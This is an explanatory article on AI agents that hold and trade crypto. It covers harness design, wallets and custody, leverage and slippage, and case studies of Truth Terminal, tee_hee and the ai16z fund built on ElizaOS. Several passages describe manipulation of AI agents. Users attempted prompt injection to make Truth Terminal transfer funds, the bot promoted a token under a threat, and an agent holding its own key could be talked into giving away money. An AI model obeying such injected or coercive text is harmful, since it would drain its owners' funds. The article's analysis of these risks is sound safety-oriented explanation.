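# AI agents given money to trade: crypto wallets, trading contests and what they returned

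## How a language model comes to hold and trade money

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It becomes a trading agent when other software runs it in a loop, gives it prices and account balances, and carries out the trades it chooses. Since 2024, people have given these agents real money, usually in cryptocurrency, and told them to make a profit. In the first Alpha Arena contest, six models traded $10,000 each. In early 2026, users of a platform called DX Terminal Pro funded 3,505 agents with their own money. Other owners have given a single agent an account and let it trade.

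A large balance at the end of such an experiment does not show how much of the trading the agent controlled or where the money came from. Both depend on how the agent holds and trades money, which is fairly simple once explained.

### One cycle of a trading agent

Alpha Arena is a convenient example because its organiser, Nof1, published the models' prompts and outputs. According to Nof1's own account of the contest, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, its software called each model every two to three minutes. Each call included fixed instructions on fees, position sizes and answer format, along with an updated report. The report listed recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, followed by the model's cash, total account value and open positions.

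The report has to be thorough because the model typically starts each call with no memory of the last one. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for agents that bet on future events, works the same way. At each step, the software lists cash, positions and current quotes, and the model replies with any orders to place.

A program must be able to read the model's reply without interpreting it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual fields of an order: side (buy or sell), size, limit price (the worst price the trader will accept) and time in force (how long the order stays open). Nof1 asked for the coin, the direction, the quantity and the amount of borrowed exposure. It also asked for a profit target, a price at which to cut losses, a condition that would void the plan, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a short justification.

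Software then checks the order. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe these checks for DX Terminal Pro, which their laboratory, DX Research Group (DXRG), ran for 21 days. The software rejected malformed orders, orders for tokens outside the permitted list and orders larger than the balance. Users could also keep trades small in two ways. They could adjust a slider, which the software turned into prompt guidance that the agents generally followed, or set a maximum trade size, which the code enforced regardless of what the model wrote.

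An order that passes goes to the exchange or the blockchain with a digital signature, which proves that the account authorised it. Ordinary code can add the signature, so the model doesn't need access to the secret key used to create it. The result is then included in the model's next prompt. After a purchase, Nof1's software showed the model its new position, with the entry price, the profit or loss so far and the exit plan the model had written earlier. Some trades happen between calls to the model. For example, a position closed automatically when the price crossed a profit target.

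The harness is everything in this loop except the model: the prompts, the displayed data, the settings, the checks and the code that places orders. DXRG calls it the operating layer. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that it determined their agents' behaviour more than anything in the strategy text did. A trading result therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and crediting either one alone is risky.

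### Wallets, keys and payments that nobody can recall

Nof1 says it uses crypto because the markets never close, data is plentiful, and outsiders can verify the trades. Crypto is also easier for an agent to access, since any program can create a wallet, whereas a bank account needs a legal person behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, calls this neutrality, meaning that the payment system treats an agent's transaction like anyone else's.

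A blockchain is a shared ledger, kept by many computers, that records which address owns what. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that a wallet stores a private key, a random code that authorises payments, rather than the coins themselves. A matching public key lets other people send money to the wallet. The bulletin likens the private key to a password and the public key to an e-mail address. Unlike a password, though, a private key can't be reset, so an owner who loses it loses access to the money permanently.

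Whoever holds the private key controls the money. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the key a bearer asset, unlike the credentials for an ordinary online service, which allow only a limited set of actions. If an agent's key is stored on the developer's server, the developer can spend the money as easily as the agent can. Alternatively, a company such as an exchange may hold the keys and let the agent place orders through an account.

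The money may instead sit in a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that releases funds only under its own rules. DX Terminal Pro worked this way. According to Barton and colleagues, the agent could swap one token for another but could not withdraw funds, change the user's settings or transfer ownership. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends this kind of delegated authority over full control of a key. The tools it lists for this are spending caps, time limits, approved counterparties, human approval above a threshold and emergency revocation.

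Such limits have to work before a payment goes out. The computers that keep the ledger build each new block of entries on the earlier ones, and once they have agreed on a block, no bank or administrator can reverse an entry in it. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warns in *What To Know About Cryptocurrency* that the payer can usually recover the money only if the recipient sends it back. Trades on Hyperliquid, the exchange that hosted Alpha Arena's first season, are also final once the network commits the block containing them, according to *Public Trader Identity* (2026).

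In traditional markets, a trade takes a day or two to settle, which leaves time to catch a mistake. Crypto Valley Journal, citing a report by the crypto exchange Bitget and the security firm SlowMist, contrasts this with crypto trades, which settle much faster. Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject, but the difference in timing is real. An agent trading crypto overnight can misplace a decimal point and spend the money before its owner wakes up.

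### Perpetual futures, leverage and liquidation

The agents on Hyperliquid traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on the price of an asset, such as bitcoin, without owning it. A long position gains when the price rises and a short position gains when it falls. Traders on one side also make periodic payments, called funding, to those on the other, which help keep the contract's price close to the asset's. According to *Public Trader Identity*, Hyperliquid averaged $6.6 billion of perpetual trading a day in July 2026, more than any other decentralised exchange.

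Traders in these contracts put up only part of a position's value. Leverage is the position's size divided by the money that backs it. With $1,000 and leverage of 10, a trader controls a $10,000 position, so a 1% price rise earns $100, or 10% of the stake, and a 1% fall loses the same amount.

Losses can therefore use up the backing long before the price reaches zero. To prevent a shortfall, the exchange requires the trader's remaining money to stay above the maintenance margin, a fixed fraction of the position's current value. If it drops below that, the exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called liquidation.

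The price at which it happens follows from a little algebra. Suppose a trader goes long on one unit at the price P_entry with leverage L. The backing is P_entry/L. If the price falls to P, the trader has lost P_entry − P, which leaves P_entry/L − (P_entry − P). Liquidation comes when this remainder equals m × P, where m is the maintenance margin as a fraction. Solving for P gives:

P_liq = P_entry × (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m)

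For an entry at 100, leverage of 10 and a maintenance margin of 1%, the liquidation price is 90/0.99, or about 90.9. A fall of roughly 9% therefore ends the trade, even if the price recovers an hour later. The liquidation price would be about 50.5 with leverage of 2 and about 96.0, only 4% below the entry, with leverage of 20. For a short position the signs flip, and the first example would be liquidated at about 108.9.

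Real liquidation prices differ somewhat from the formula's. Hyperliquid's rules, *Liquidations*, set the maintenance margin between 1.25% and 16.7% depending on the asset, so liquidation comes sooner there than in the 1% example. The formula also assumes isolated margin, where a fixed sum backs one position. Under cross margin, the whole account backs several positions, so the liquidation price depends on how all of them are doing. Funding payments can also shift it.

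When Hyperliquid liquidates a position, it first tries to close it on the open market, and the trader keeps any backing that remains. If the trader's money falls below two thirds of the maintenance margin before that succeeds, a pool called the liquidator vault takes over the position and its remaining backing.

### Memecoins and slippage

Many other agents have dealt in memecoins, crypto tokens with no underlying business whose price depends on attention, which is spread very unevenly. In a play-money simulation that DXRG ran before DX Terminal Pro, agents created 5,777 tokens. Barton and colleagues report that most never attracted a set minimum number of traders, while a few drew most of the interest.

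The usual way to value a holding is to multiply the number of tokens by the latest price. This assumes that buyers would take every token at that price, which is often badly wrong for a memecoin. Slippage is the gap between the quoted price and the price a trader gets, and it is larger for big orders in thinly traded markets.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Memecoins often trade against a pool, a smart contract that holds some of the token and some money and sets the price by formula. In a common design, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same after each trade, ignoring fees. Suppose the pool holds 10 million tokens and $100,000, so the quoted price is one cent. An agent with 100 million tokens then has a holding worth $1 million at the quoted price.

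If the agent sells everything, the pool ends up with 110 million tokens. Keeping the product constant leaves about $9,091 in the pool, so the agent receives about $90,909, or 9% of the headline value. No seller could get more than the $100,000 in the pool. Even one hundredth of the holding, quoted at $10,000, would sell for only $9,091.

The agent could sell slowly to give new buyers time to put money into the pool. But the ledger is public, and other holders may rush to sell when they see a large wallet selling. Algithami writes that on many blockchains, other traders can also see an order before it goes through and place their own orders around it, at the first trader's expense.

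A harness can guard against the worst slippage with a limit that cancels a trade if the price moves too far. DX Terminal Pro's contracts allowed limits from 0.1% to 50%. Slippage is also a reason for some caution about paper trading, which simulates trades at live prices without real money. A simulator that fills every order at the quoted price leaves out the cost of slippage. Nof1 ran its contest with real money partly because paper trading cannot reproduce all the difficulties of executing trades.

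### Three ways a balance can grow

Trading profit is what an agent makes, after fees, when it sells something for more than it paid or when its open positions gain value. Of the three sources, only trading profit could reflect skill at trading, though most of it may come from a rising market.

The second source is gifts. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send it money or tokens, and the agent doesn't have to do anything to receive them.

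The third is a rise in the price of a token tied to the agent, typically a memecoin that people buy because the agent is famous. If the agent's wallet holds a lot of that token, the wallet's value rises as the agent gets more publicity.

Trading profits, gifts and gains on gifted tokens are easy to confuse. A hypothetical agent starts with $1,000 and makes $50 from trading. An admirer sends it a million tokens named after it, worth a tenth of a cent each, which adds $1,000. The token then rises to five cents, which adds another $49,000. The wallet's balance is now $51,050, about fifty times the starting sum, but only $50 of it came from trading. Slippage might well prevent the agent from ever turning the $49,000 into cash.

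### Five questions about autonomy

People call all these agents autonomous, though the word covers very different arrangements. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cautions that an agent with a wallet remains under human control, because its operators can shut down the model or the servers it runs on. Five questions distinguish the kinds of control that matter when an agent handles money.

- Who set the goal? In Alpha Arena it was Nof1, which told every model to maximise profit. An agent can have wide freedom over its methods and none over its aim.
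- Who chose each transaction? The agent may pick the asset, the size and the moment. At the other extreme, people make the trades and the agent supplies the talk around them.
- Who approved it? Algithami sorts systems along a range, from agents that only analyse data, through agents that draft transactions or act under delegated permission, to agents that sign for themselves.
- Who held the keys? Someone else with a copy of the private key could have moved the money, whatever the agent chose to do.
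- Who could limit or stop the agent? In DX Terminal Pro users could not pick an ordinary trade, but they could rewrite the agent's strategy, pause it or order an emergency sale of what it held.

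## Truth Terminal, the chatbot whose followers made it rich

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. In October 2024 it became famous as the first AI millionaire, because a crypto wallet set aside for it held memecoins quoted at just over $1 million. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to a profile by the journalist Burt Helm. The bot could write posts but not trade. Other people gave it the coins, its posts helped make them popular, and Ayrey looked after the wallet.

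### From two talking chatbots to a memecoin

Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms on 19 March 2024, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. In the project, two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, talked to each other without a person taking part. Drawing on conversations with Ayrey, Blake Dodge reports in Pirate Wires that he prompted one copy to dwell on consciousness and self-awareness and the other to imitate a computer, which moved it away from the usual manner of a helpful assistant.

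Ayrey's website stored about 9,000 of these conversations. He says roughly a third drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the two copies made up a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey found this funny and rather catchy, and in April he published a mock-academic paper about it with Claude as co-author.

Ayrey then built a model meant to talk like him. Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that he started from Llama 70b, a model that anyone can download and modify, and trained it further on his own conversations with Claude Opus. Ayrey recalled using perhaps 500 megabytes of data in an interview with Zarinah Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

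Because of a coding mistake, Ayrey's software gave far too much weight to exchanges in which something he said made Claude refuse. These included his requests for crude goatse jokes, so the model picked up his most provocative side and much less of his curiosity. Ayrey described the result to Dodge as funny, misaligned and fond of the goatse religion. He gave it an X account in June 2024, according to Blockworks.

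Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, whose name the ai16z fund later played on, was among the bot's first few dozen followers. In early July he negotiated with it in public. The bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator, according to the Daily Dot. Andreessen agreed to a one-time grant and sent about 0.866 bitcoin, then worth $50,000. The bot produced the bitcoin address, but Ayrey admitted that he had trimmed the word "reflections" from the end of it, according to Moneycessity's *This AI just changed investing forever*.

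The bot kept posting about goatse, including about a "new species" called Goatseus Maximus. On 10 October someone launched a memecoin of that name, GOAT for short, on pump.fun, a website where people can create tokens on the Solana blockchain. An X user then invited the bot to post a Solana address where people could send it GOAT. The bot replied with one, people sent it tokens, and it endorsed the coin in its posts.

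GOAT's creator was anonymous. Many traders believed that the bot had created it, but Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reported at the time that Ayrey said neither he nor Truth Terminal had done so. According to Lazar, Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar, which is suggestive but doesn't identify the creator. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that Andreessen denied owning GOAT or having any connection with it.

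### A million dollars on paper

Arkham, which tracks blockchain wallets, valued Truth Terminal's wallet at about $656,000 on 15 October 2024. The wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, and other memecoins that Arkham suspected people had sent as marketing.

Lazar gives the same number of GOAT tokens for 20 October, the day the holding passed $1 million, so the increase came from the token's price. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* and Lazar recorded further price swings over the next few days. Multiplying each price by 1.93 million tokens gives the following values.

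| Date in 2024 | GOAT price | Quoted value of 1.93 million GOAT | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | about $0.33 | $635,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October | $0.52 | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 21 October, at the low | $0.21 | $405,000 | The Defiant |
| High between 21 and 25 October | $0.85 | $1.6 million | Lazar |
| 25 October | about $0.70 | $1.35 million | Lazar |

On 20 October, a post contained the word "grouops", and some followers took the misspelling as proof that a human was typing. Holders sold, and GOAT lost nearly 60% of its price on 21 October. Ayrey replied that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X in one session, because it starts to imitate what it has read. That explanation is reasonable, since language models do misspell words. The sell-off suggests that the coin's appeal depended on buyers believing a machine wrote the posts.

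On 25 October Lazar guessed that the wallet could sell its GOAT for a good part of the quoted value, because so many people were trading the coin. This is plausible for GOAT, since the wallet held only about 0.2% of the supply.

It was much less plausible for the rest of the collection. Promoters kept sending the bot their own tokens, hoping that it would post about them or that others would notice them in a famous wallet. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* called this cheap advertising. By then, fans had searched the old Claude conversations and found the outline of another coin, SCOOP.

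According to CryptoRank, by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 donated memecoins with a quoted value of $43 million, but the bot's managers could not readily sell them without essentially killing the projects. So most of the $43 million was probably never available to anyone. A promoter can greatly raise the wallet's quoted value by creating a token, sending a large share of it to the wallet and trading a few tokens at a high price, even if nobody has offered to buy the wallet's share at that price.

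### The Fartcoin sale

Fartcoin, a donated token also inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025, according to Dodge. That figure is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence.

Ayrey and a financial committee for Truth Terminal discussed early that month how to manage the holdings without disrupting the market. ChainCatcher, summarising Ayrey's account, reports that they accepted an anonymous offer for part of the Fartcoin and completed the deal at noon on 21 January. The sale was over-the-counter, meaning it was arranged privately instead of through an exchange. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the price.

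BeInCrypto's *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* valued the sale at $25 million and reported a 13% fall in the price over 24 hours. This is the clearest case of the wallet's paper wealth turning into money. However, the $25 million may be the tokens' market value rather than the sum paid, which could be lower because a buyer who accepts limits on resale would normally ask for a discount.

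Some of the proceeds went into more GOAT, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. CoinGape, citing the blockchain tracker Lookonchain, reported that a large, unidentified holder had swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. The holder was probably the bot's own treasury. Adding 3.07 million to its original 1.93 million gives 5 million GOAT, or 0.5% of the supply of about a billion, which matches the share IQ.wiki gives for Truth Terminal after the sale. If so, the GOAT purchase equaled only about a twentieth of the reported $25 million.

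In hindsight, the sale looks very well timed. The swap implies a price of about $1.33 per Fartcoin. Rabbit (2026), in *What Is Fartcoin?*, a guide on a crypto-data site, says the coin later fell 92% from its high of $2.48, which would put it at about 20 cents. Tokens worth $25 million at the January price would then be worth about $3.7 million. Any Fartcoin the treasury kept has lost value at the same rate, so the $43 million figure from January 2025 is a poor guide to what it owned in 2026.

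People gave the treasury the Fartcoin it sold, other people bid up the price, and a human committee decided when to sell, so none of this is trading profit in the ordinary sense.

### Who wrote the posts, and who picked them

In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) described the bot as "an autonomous chatbot" that produces its content independently. On 21 October 2024, Ayrey made the narrower claim that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not insert messages into its prompts.

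Others described a good deal of human involvement. Blockworks reported that Ayrey approved the posts before they appeared. Lazar wrote that Ayrey filtered out racism, though not sexual content, and chose which posts the bot would answer. Ayrey himself mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

These accounts are compatible because the model wrote the text and Ayrey chose which parts of it other people would read. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, because each word is partly a matter of chance. Ayrey told Agnew that he selected branches, meaning alternative continuations, and moved from one to the next looking for something new. He was unsure where the "agent" was in this arrangement.

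Choosing among drafts in this way can greatly change what the account posts. Suppose, as an invented example, that one draft in 20 praises a particular coin. If the operator always publishes the first draft, about 5% of the posts will praise it. If he reads 20 drafts for each post, the chance that at least one praises the coin is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. He could therefore make about 64% of the posts praise the coin without writing a word or changing the prompt.

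None of these accounts shows Ayrey doing that for GOAT, though he had a motive, since he owned 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000 on 21 October. He said that these were gifts, that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, and that he had made no trades since the excitement began. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* (2024), he felt he knew too much about how the bot worked for trading to be fair. Still, because a human chose among the drafts, outsiders can't tell how strongly the model alone would have promoted the coin.

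The Andreessen grant raises the same problem. Blockworks asked why the bot had responded so well to him when hundreds of others were promoting their own tokens to it, and guessed that Ayrey had nudged it. Protos argued that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey and that both men played up the story. Protos is right that a person had to receive the bitcoin, but what Andreessen believed is harder to establish.

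The audience also influenced the bot. According to Dodge, it once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts.

### Who held the wallet

On 21 October 2024, Ayrey wrote publicly that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or a similar legal entity. He said he would leave its holdings alone until it had a transparent way of making decisions. The Daily Dot found that somebody had moved most of the bitcoin grant through a series of other wallets, but it could not tell whether the bot was involved.

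Two days after Ayrey's statement, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, asked the bot whether its creator fully controlled its wallet and offered to set up one that it could control. Truth Terminal, which could not send money itself, had earlier posted that it had "no personal autonomy because I have no wallet". It replied by asking Armstrong the species of someone called Russell, possibly his dog. A memecoin named Russell promptly rose, IQ.wiki reports.

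Lazar notes that many people tried to trick the bot into transferring funds by prompt injection, which means writing text that a model will mistake for instructions. The money was safe from these attempts because the bot could act only through Ayrey.

In late October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a token called Infinite Backrooms. Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, attributes the takeover to a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card the attacker controls and can then receive the victim's login codes. The token reached a market value of $25 million before it fell 98%, and the hackers made about $600,000.

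In November the blockchain investigator ZachXBT accused a former professional *Fortnite* player known as Serpent of being behind this and several similar scams. The Defiant's *Fortnite player gambles away $3.5M from memecoin rug pulls* reports the allegation that the scams took about $3.5 million and the money was spent on gambling. Buyers trusted the post because it appeared to come from the man behind Truth Terminal, and the hackers needed only his phone number to impersonate him.

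Ayrey set up the promised legal entity, a foundation, in early 2025 to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. According to IQ.wiki, he did so because existing law treated the bot's growing assets as his personal property, with tax consequences. In a statement carried by Coinlive, Ayrey called the foundation a short-term form of guardianship and said the ultimate goal was to make the bot "a sovereign, independent entity". CoinGape reports that he also assembled a council to act as its agents and advocates. He later announced that the last transfer of the treasury was under way, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*.

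A foundation can sign contracts and own property, which a chatbot can't. It also spreads control beyond one man. But people still make the decisions, and the early sale of Fartcoin to an anonymous buyer was not very transparent.

The custodians also have good reason not to carry out every proposal in the model's output. Dodge writes that in later conversations Truth Terminal repeatedly offered to give Ayrey, its creator, all its memecoin money. A custodian who treated those offers as binding would have given him the entire treasury.

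### tee_hee and the proof that no human holds the key

Nobody except Ayrey could check whether he relayed Truth Terminal's words faithfully. Nous Research, an AI company, made this complaint when it presented tee_hee, a bot that its staff built with members of Teleport and Flashbots. A creator who has an account's password can post or delete without detection. Promising to forget the password doesn't help, because people can't forget things on purpose, and others couldn't verify it if they did.

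To ensure that no human ever knew the secrets, the builders ran tee_hee inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where a program runs in isolation. The processor prevents even the machine's administrator from reading the program's secrets or changing its code while it runs.

The crypto wallet was the easy part. The program generated the private key for an Ethereum address inside the protected area and never sent it out. The X account took more work, since a human had to open it first:

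1. The builders gave the program the login for an e-mail account at a provider that allows accounts without a recovery option.
2. The program checked that no recovery option existed, then replaced the e-mail password with a new one that it had generated itself.
3. It logged in to X through an automated browser and changed that password in the same way.
4. It linked the X account to the secured e-mail address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
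5. It obtained an access token, a credential that lets software use an account directly, and began to post every 30 minutes.

The fourth step also blocks the kind of SIM swap Ayrey suffered, because the account no longer has a phone number to steal.

The hardware gives outsiders evidence that all this happened through remote attestation, a signed certificate that describes the program running in the protected area. The certificate includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It also names the X account, which the program adds only after it has reset the password. A chain of digital signatures leads back to the chip's manufacturer, Intel. A sceptic can read the published source code, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the certificate. The announcement made this harder because it still read "TODO" in several places where it promised links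 to the files.

If the fingerprints match and the hardware is sound, the certificate shows that the stated program controls the account and that its developers did not have the password when the program took over. This is much stronger evidence of who holds the keys than Ayrey's word.

It leaves other kinds of human control in place, some of which the builders acknowledge. They could turn off the machine. After seven days the program would reveal the account credentials to them, so that they could recover the account or move it to a new bot. The language model ran elsewhere, and the builders had to trust a service called OpenRouter to pass on the model's answers faithfully. Anyone who tampered with the answers there could have changed what tee_hee posted without affecting the certificate.

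People also wrote the program and its instructions. A certificate can prove that nobody has changed a program, but it would be just as valid if the program contained a rule to praise its developer's favourite coin. A reader would have to find that rule in the source code. Nous Research argues that an AI without such a certificate is only "a very sophisticated puppet", but this defines autonomy mostly by who has the password.

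Exclusive control can also make an agent's money less safe. tee_hee could send and receive ether, the currency of Ethereum. Secure hardware protects a key from thieves, but it will still sign a foolish payment if the model chooses to make one. In its posts, Truth Terminal yielded to a threat about a bathtub. If the same model had been able to sign payments by itself, with its key sealed in a chip, a stranger might have talked it into giving away the whole treasury, and Ayrey could not have stopped it.

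## The ai16z fund and agents built on ElizaOS

The San Francisco programmer Shaw Walters launched the ai16z fund in October 2024, while Truth Terminal's wallet was making headlines. Truth Terminal had become rich more or less by accident, but Walters planned for an AI persona to eventually choose the fund's investments. The fund's name was a play on that of the venture capital firm a16z, and he called the persona Marc AIndreessen after the firm's co-founder. The fund's token peaked at a market value of more than $2.6 billion in January 2025. When the project changed its name shortly afterwards, its website still listed the "autonomous investor" as work in progress.

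### How the fund raised money

Walters used daos.fun, a website where people raise money from strangers to trade with. Each fund is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that pools money on a blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *From Memecoins to Meme Hedge Funds*, an organiser sets a target and has a week to reach it. If the fund succeeds, contributors receive its tokens and the organiser takes control of the money. ChainCatcher reports that ai16z raised 420.69 SOL, the currency of Solana. The number is a joke, and the sum was worth tens of thousands of dollars.

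A token was a claim on the fund's holdings at the end of its term, which for ai16z was 24 October 2025. On that date daos.fun would freeze the fund's wallet, and holders could destroy their tokens in exchange for a proportionate share of its contents. Until then they could sell their tokens to other people at whatever price they could get. SolanaFloor describes an even split of profits between organiser and investors, but ai16z gave its carry, the managers' share of profits, as 8%.

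The small size of the raise left ownership very concentrated. Elijah, a buyer, says in *ai16z Recap*, the project's record of its first week, that he spent the 80 SOL in his wallet and got 17% of the tokens. He gave some to Walters, who hadn't managed to buy any. He then pledged 11% of the supply to a fund for developers. Those tokens went into a multisig wallet, which pays out only when several keyholders sign.

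### A hundred dollars of token for each dollar of assets

Within days of the launch, the real Marc Andreessen posted a screenshot of the persona's profile with the words "GAUNTLET THROWN". The token's market value rose to $96.6 million, then fell by about half. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) put the fund's assets at around $1 million on 27 October. Buyers at the peak therefore paid about $97 for every dollar in the treasury. Elijah had paid 80 SOL for tokens that were later quoted at more than $16 million.

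Most of the $1 million was in degenai, a memecoin tied to DegenSpartanAI, another of Walters' agents. The *ai16z Recap* says the DAO had been sent "a large amount" of degenai, and that the people behind an unofficial coin named after the persona had sent 4.2% of their supply. Neither the fund's records nor The Block gives an exact total for these gifts. The fund was three days old and had raised far less than $1 million, so donated tokens and their rising prices probably accounted for most of the treasury at that point.

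The fund also planned to put a 1% management fee and the carry towards buying more degenai, according to notes from a public question session, ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024). ElizaOS's documentation page *Degen Spartan AI* says that ai16z became the coin's biggest holder. This is somewhat circular, because each purchase supports the price of a coin the fund already owns. As the biggest holder, the fund would also have the most trouble selling at the quoted price.

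By early 2025 the treasury was much larger. ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, the website from the time of the renaming, claimed more than $25 million under management and more than 45,000 "partners". It listed the fund's investment area as "Memes, for now." Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, a summary of a later lawsuit, reports that the token had peaked on 2 January at about $2.47, with a total market value above $2.6 billion. On these figures, which are some weeks apart, the token's market value was again roughly a hundred times the fund's assets.

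Investment returns on a treasury of that size can't explain a $2.6 billion valuation. Buyers were betting that the fund would grow much larger or that somebody else would pay more. Some may have wanted a stake in Walters' software, which was becoming popular with developers. He later wrote, however, that he owned the intellectual property himself.

### The marketplace of trust

The most original part of the plan was a method for deciding whose tips the AI should follow. People with enough ai16z tokens would get access to a chat with the persona, where they could recommend coins. The "marketplace of trust" would then judge them by their record. ElizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, the project's page on the persona, and the *ai16z Recap* describe roughly this sequence:

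1. A member names a coin and says how confident they are in it.
2. The software makes a simulated purchase at market prices and follows what happens.
3. A good result raises the member's trust score, which runs from 0 to 1, and a bad one lowers it.
4. Later tips from that member count for more or less accordingly. The number of tokens the member owns also affects their influence.
5. A public leaderboard shows names and scores, but no wallets.

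Keeping score is sensible because crypto promoters often recommend coins that they want to sell, and a score means that empty enthusiasm hurts a person's reputation. However, the documentation gives no formula for combining the score with token ownership, and the two can conflict. The launch statement presented ownership as protection against manipulation, but weighting by ownership would also have given a lot of influence to someone like Elijah, whose stake showed only that he had bought early, not that he had good judgement.

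A good record can also come from luck. Suppose tips succeed half the time and one person runs 64 accounts that make random recommendations. After six rounds, one account on average will have been right every time. Requiring members to own tokens makes running many accounts more expensive, but not impossible.

Simulated trades also don't capture how a fund's real purchase can push up the price of a thinly traded coin. A trusted member could recommend a coin they already owned, wait for the fund to buy it, and sell at the higher price. The project's own page lists gaming, collusion and unequal information as risks, with proposed remedies such as anomaly detection and making people stake something on their reputation. Hiding wallets from the leaderboard was supposed to reduce bad incentives, but it would also make it harder for other members to see whether someone owned the coins they recommended.

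### Who made the trades

At launch, the rules of daos.fun gave the fund's organiser control of the money. The bot could write posts and reply to people, but its ability to trade was still being built. Walters wrote some of the code live during a broadcast on 25 October. In notes on that broadcast, ai16z (2024) set a goal for the bot to act on the blockchain directly, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf."

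ai16z's launch statement, signed by its AI agent, Marc AIndreessen, promised "a high degree of autonomy" in the early stages, and The Block described the agent as in charge of the fund. According to Claim Depot's summary of the lawsuit, the news site Protos reported on 30 October that humans were operating the agent.

The project planned three phases: testing, virtual trading and live trading. In the virtual phase the marketplace of trust would run on simulated trades, without custody of any tokens. Real sales did follow at some stage, under what the documentation calls the "liquidation phase". Here the word just means selling off holdings, with no borrowed money involved. The rules depended on how much of a coin people had traded in the previous 24 hours:

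- If the volume was under $500,000, the software could sell at most $500 of the coin at a time, with at least five hours between sales.
- If it was over $500,000, the software waited for someone to buy and then sold an amount equal to a random 20% to 40% of that purchase.

These rules are reasonable precautions against slippage, but they make selling very slow. A limit of $500 every five hours allows about $2,400 a day, so a $1 million holding in a thinly traded coin would take well over a year to sell. An ordinary script could follow both rules without a language model. People had chosen the strategy, and the software seems to have controlled only the timing and amounts, which were random.

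According to the documentation, 70% of profits went into ai16z tokens, and the fund had bought over 200,000 of them. Even at the token's highest price, 200,000 would have cost less than $500,000, a tiny amount compared with a market value in the billions. When the fund sold coins it had received as gifts, the "profits" it spent on its own token were donations.

The website from the time of the renaming is inconsistent about whether AI agents were already trading autonomously. According to one passage, AI agents use the DAO's assets "to execute precise trade strategies", but further down the team says it is "continuing to work on" the autonomous investor. Neither the site nor the documentation identifies an investment that the model chose and made by itself, so there is no trading record by which to judge its skill.

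### How ElizaOS works

ElizaOS, originally called Eliza, is the free, open-source software that Walters and other developers wrote for these agents. It outlasted the fund and became a rival to Virtuals, a platform for launching agents with their own tokens. Suppose that an owner asks an ElizaOS agent in a chat to exchange some SOL for another coin. The software handles the request in this order:

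1. It loads the character file, a text file that defines the agent. According to *Eliza* (2025), a paper on the software, this file contains the agent's backstory and traits and specifies which company's language model to use. Other entries can include sample conversations and instructions on style.
2. Providers add current information. The standard ones supply the time, facts from the conversation and a "boredom" level calculated from recent messages. A trading agent also needs providers for wallet balances and prices.
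3. The software retrieves relevant memories from a database. This lets the agent refer to last week's conversation or an earlier trade.
4. The model reads all of this with the owner's message, writes a reply and decides whether to call an action. An action is something the software can do, such as post a message or swap two tokens.
5. A plugin carries out the action. Plugins are add-on packages that connect the agent to outside services, such as X, Discord or a blockchain. The wallet plugin prepares the transaction and signs it.
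6. The software saves the exchange to memory, where it can influence later decisions.

The fifth step involves the private key. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a security study from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, explains that ElizaOS does not give the model keys or passwords. The model therefore can't accidentally publish a key, but it can still call the plugin to spend the money. The ai16z team planned to move its agent into a trusted execution environment like tee_hee's, which would have hidden the key from the server's operators as well. The team's notes from October 2024 say that it was still using test servers.

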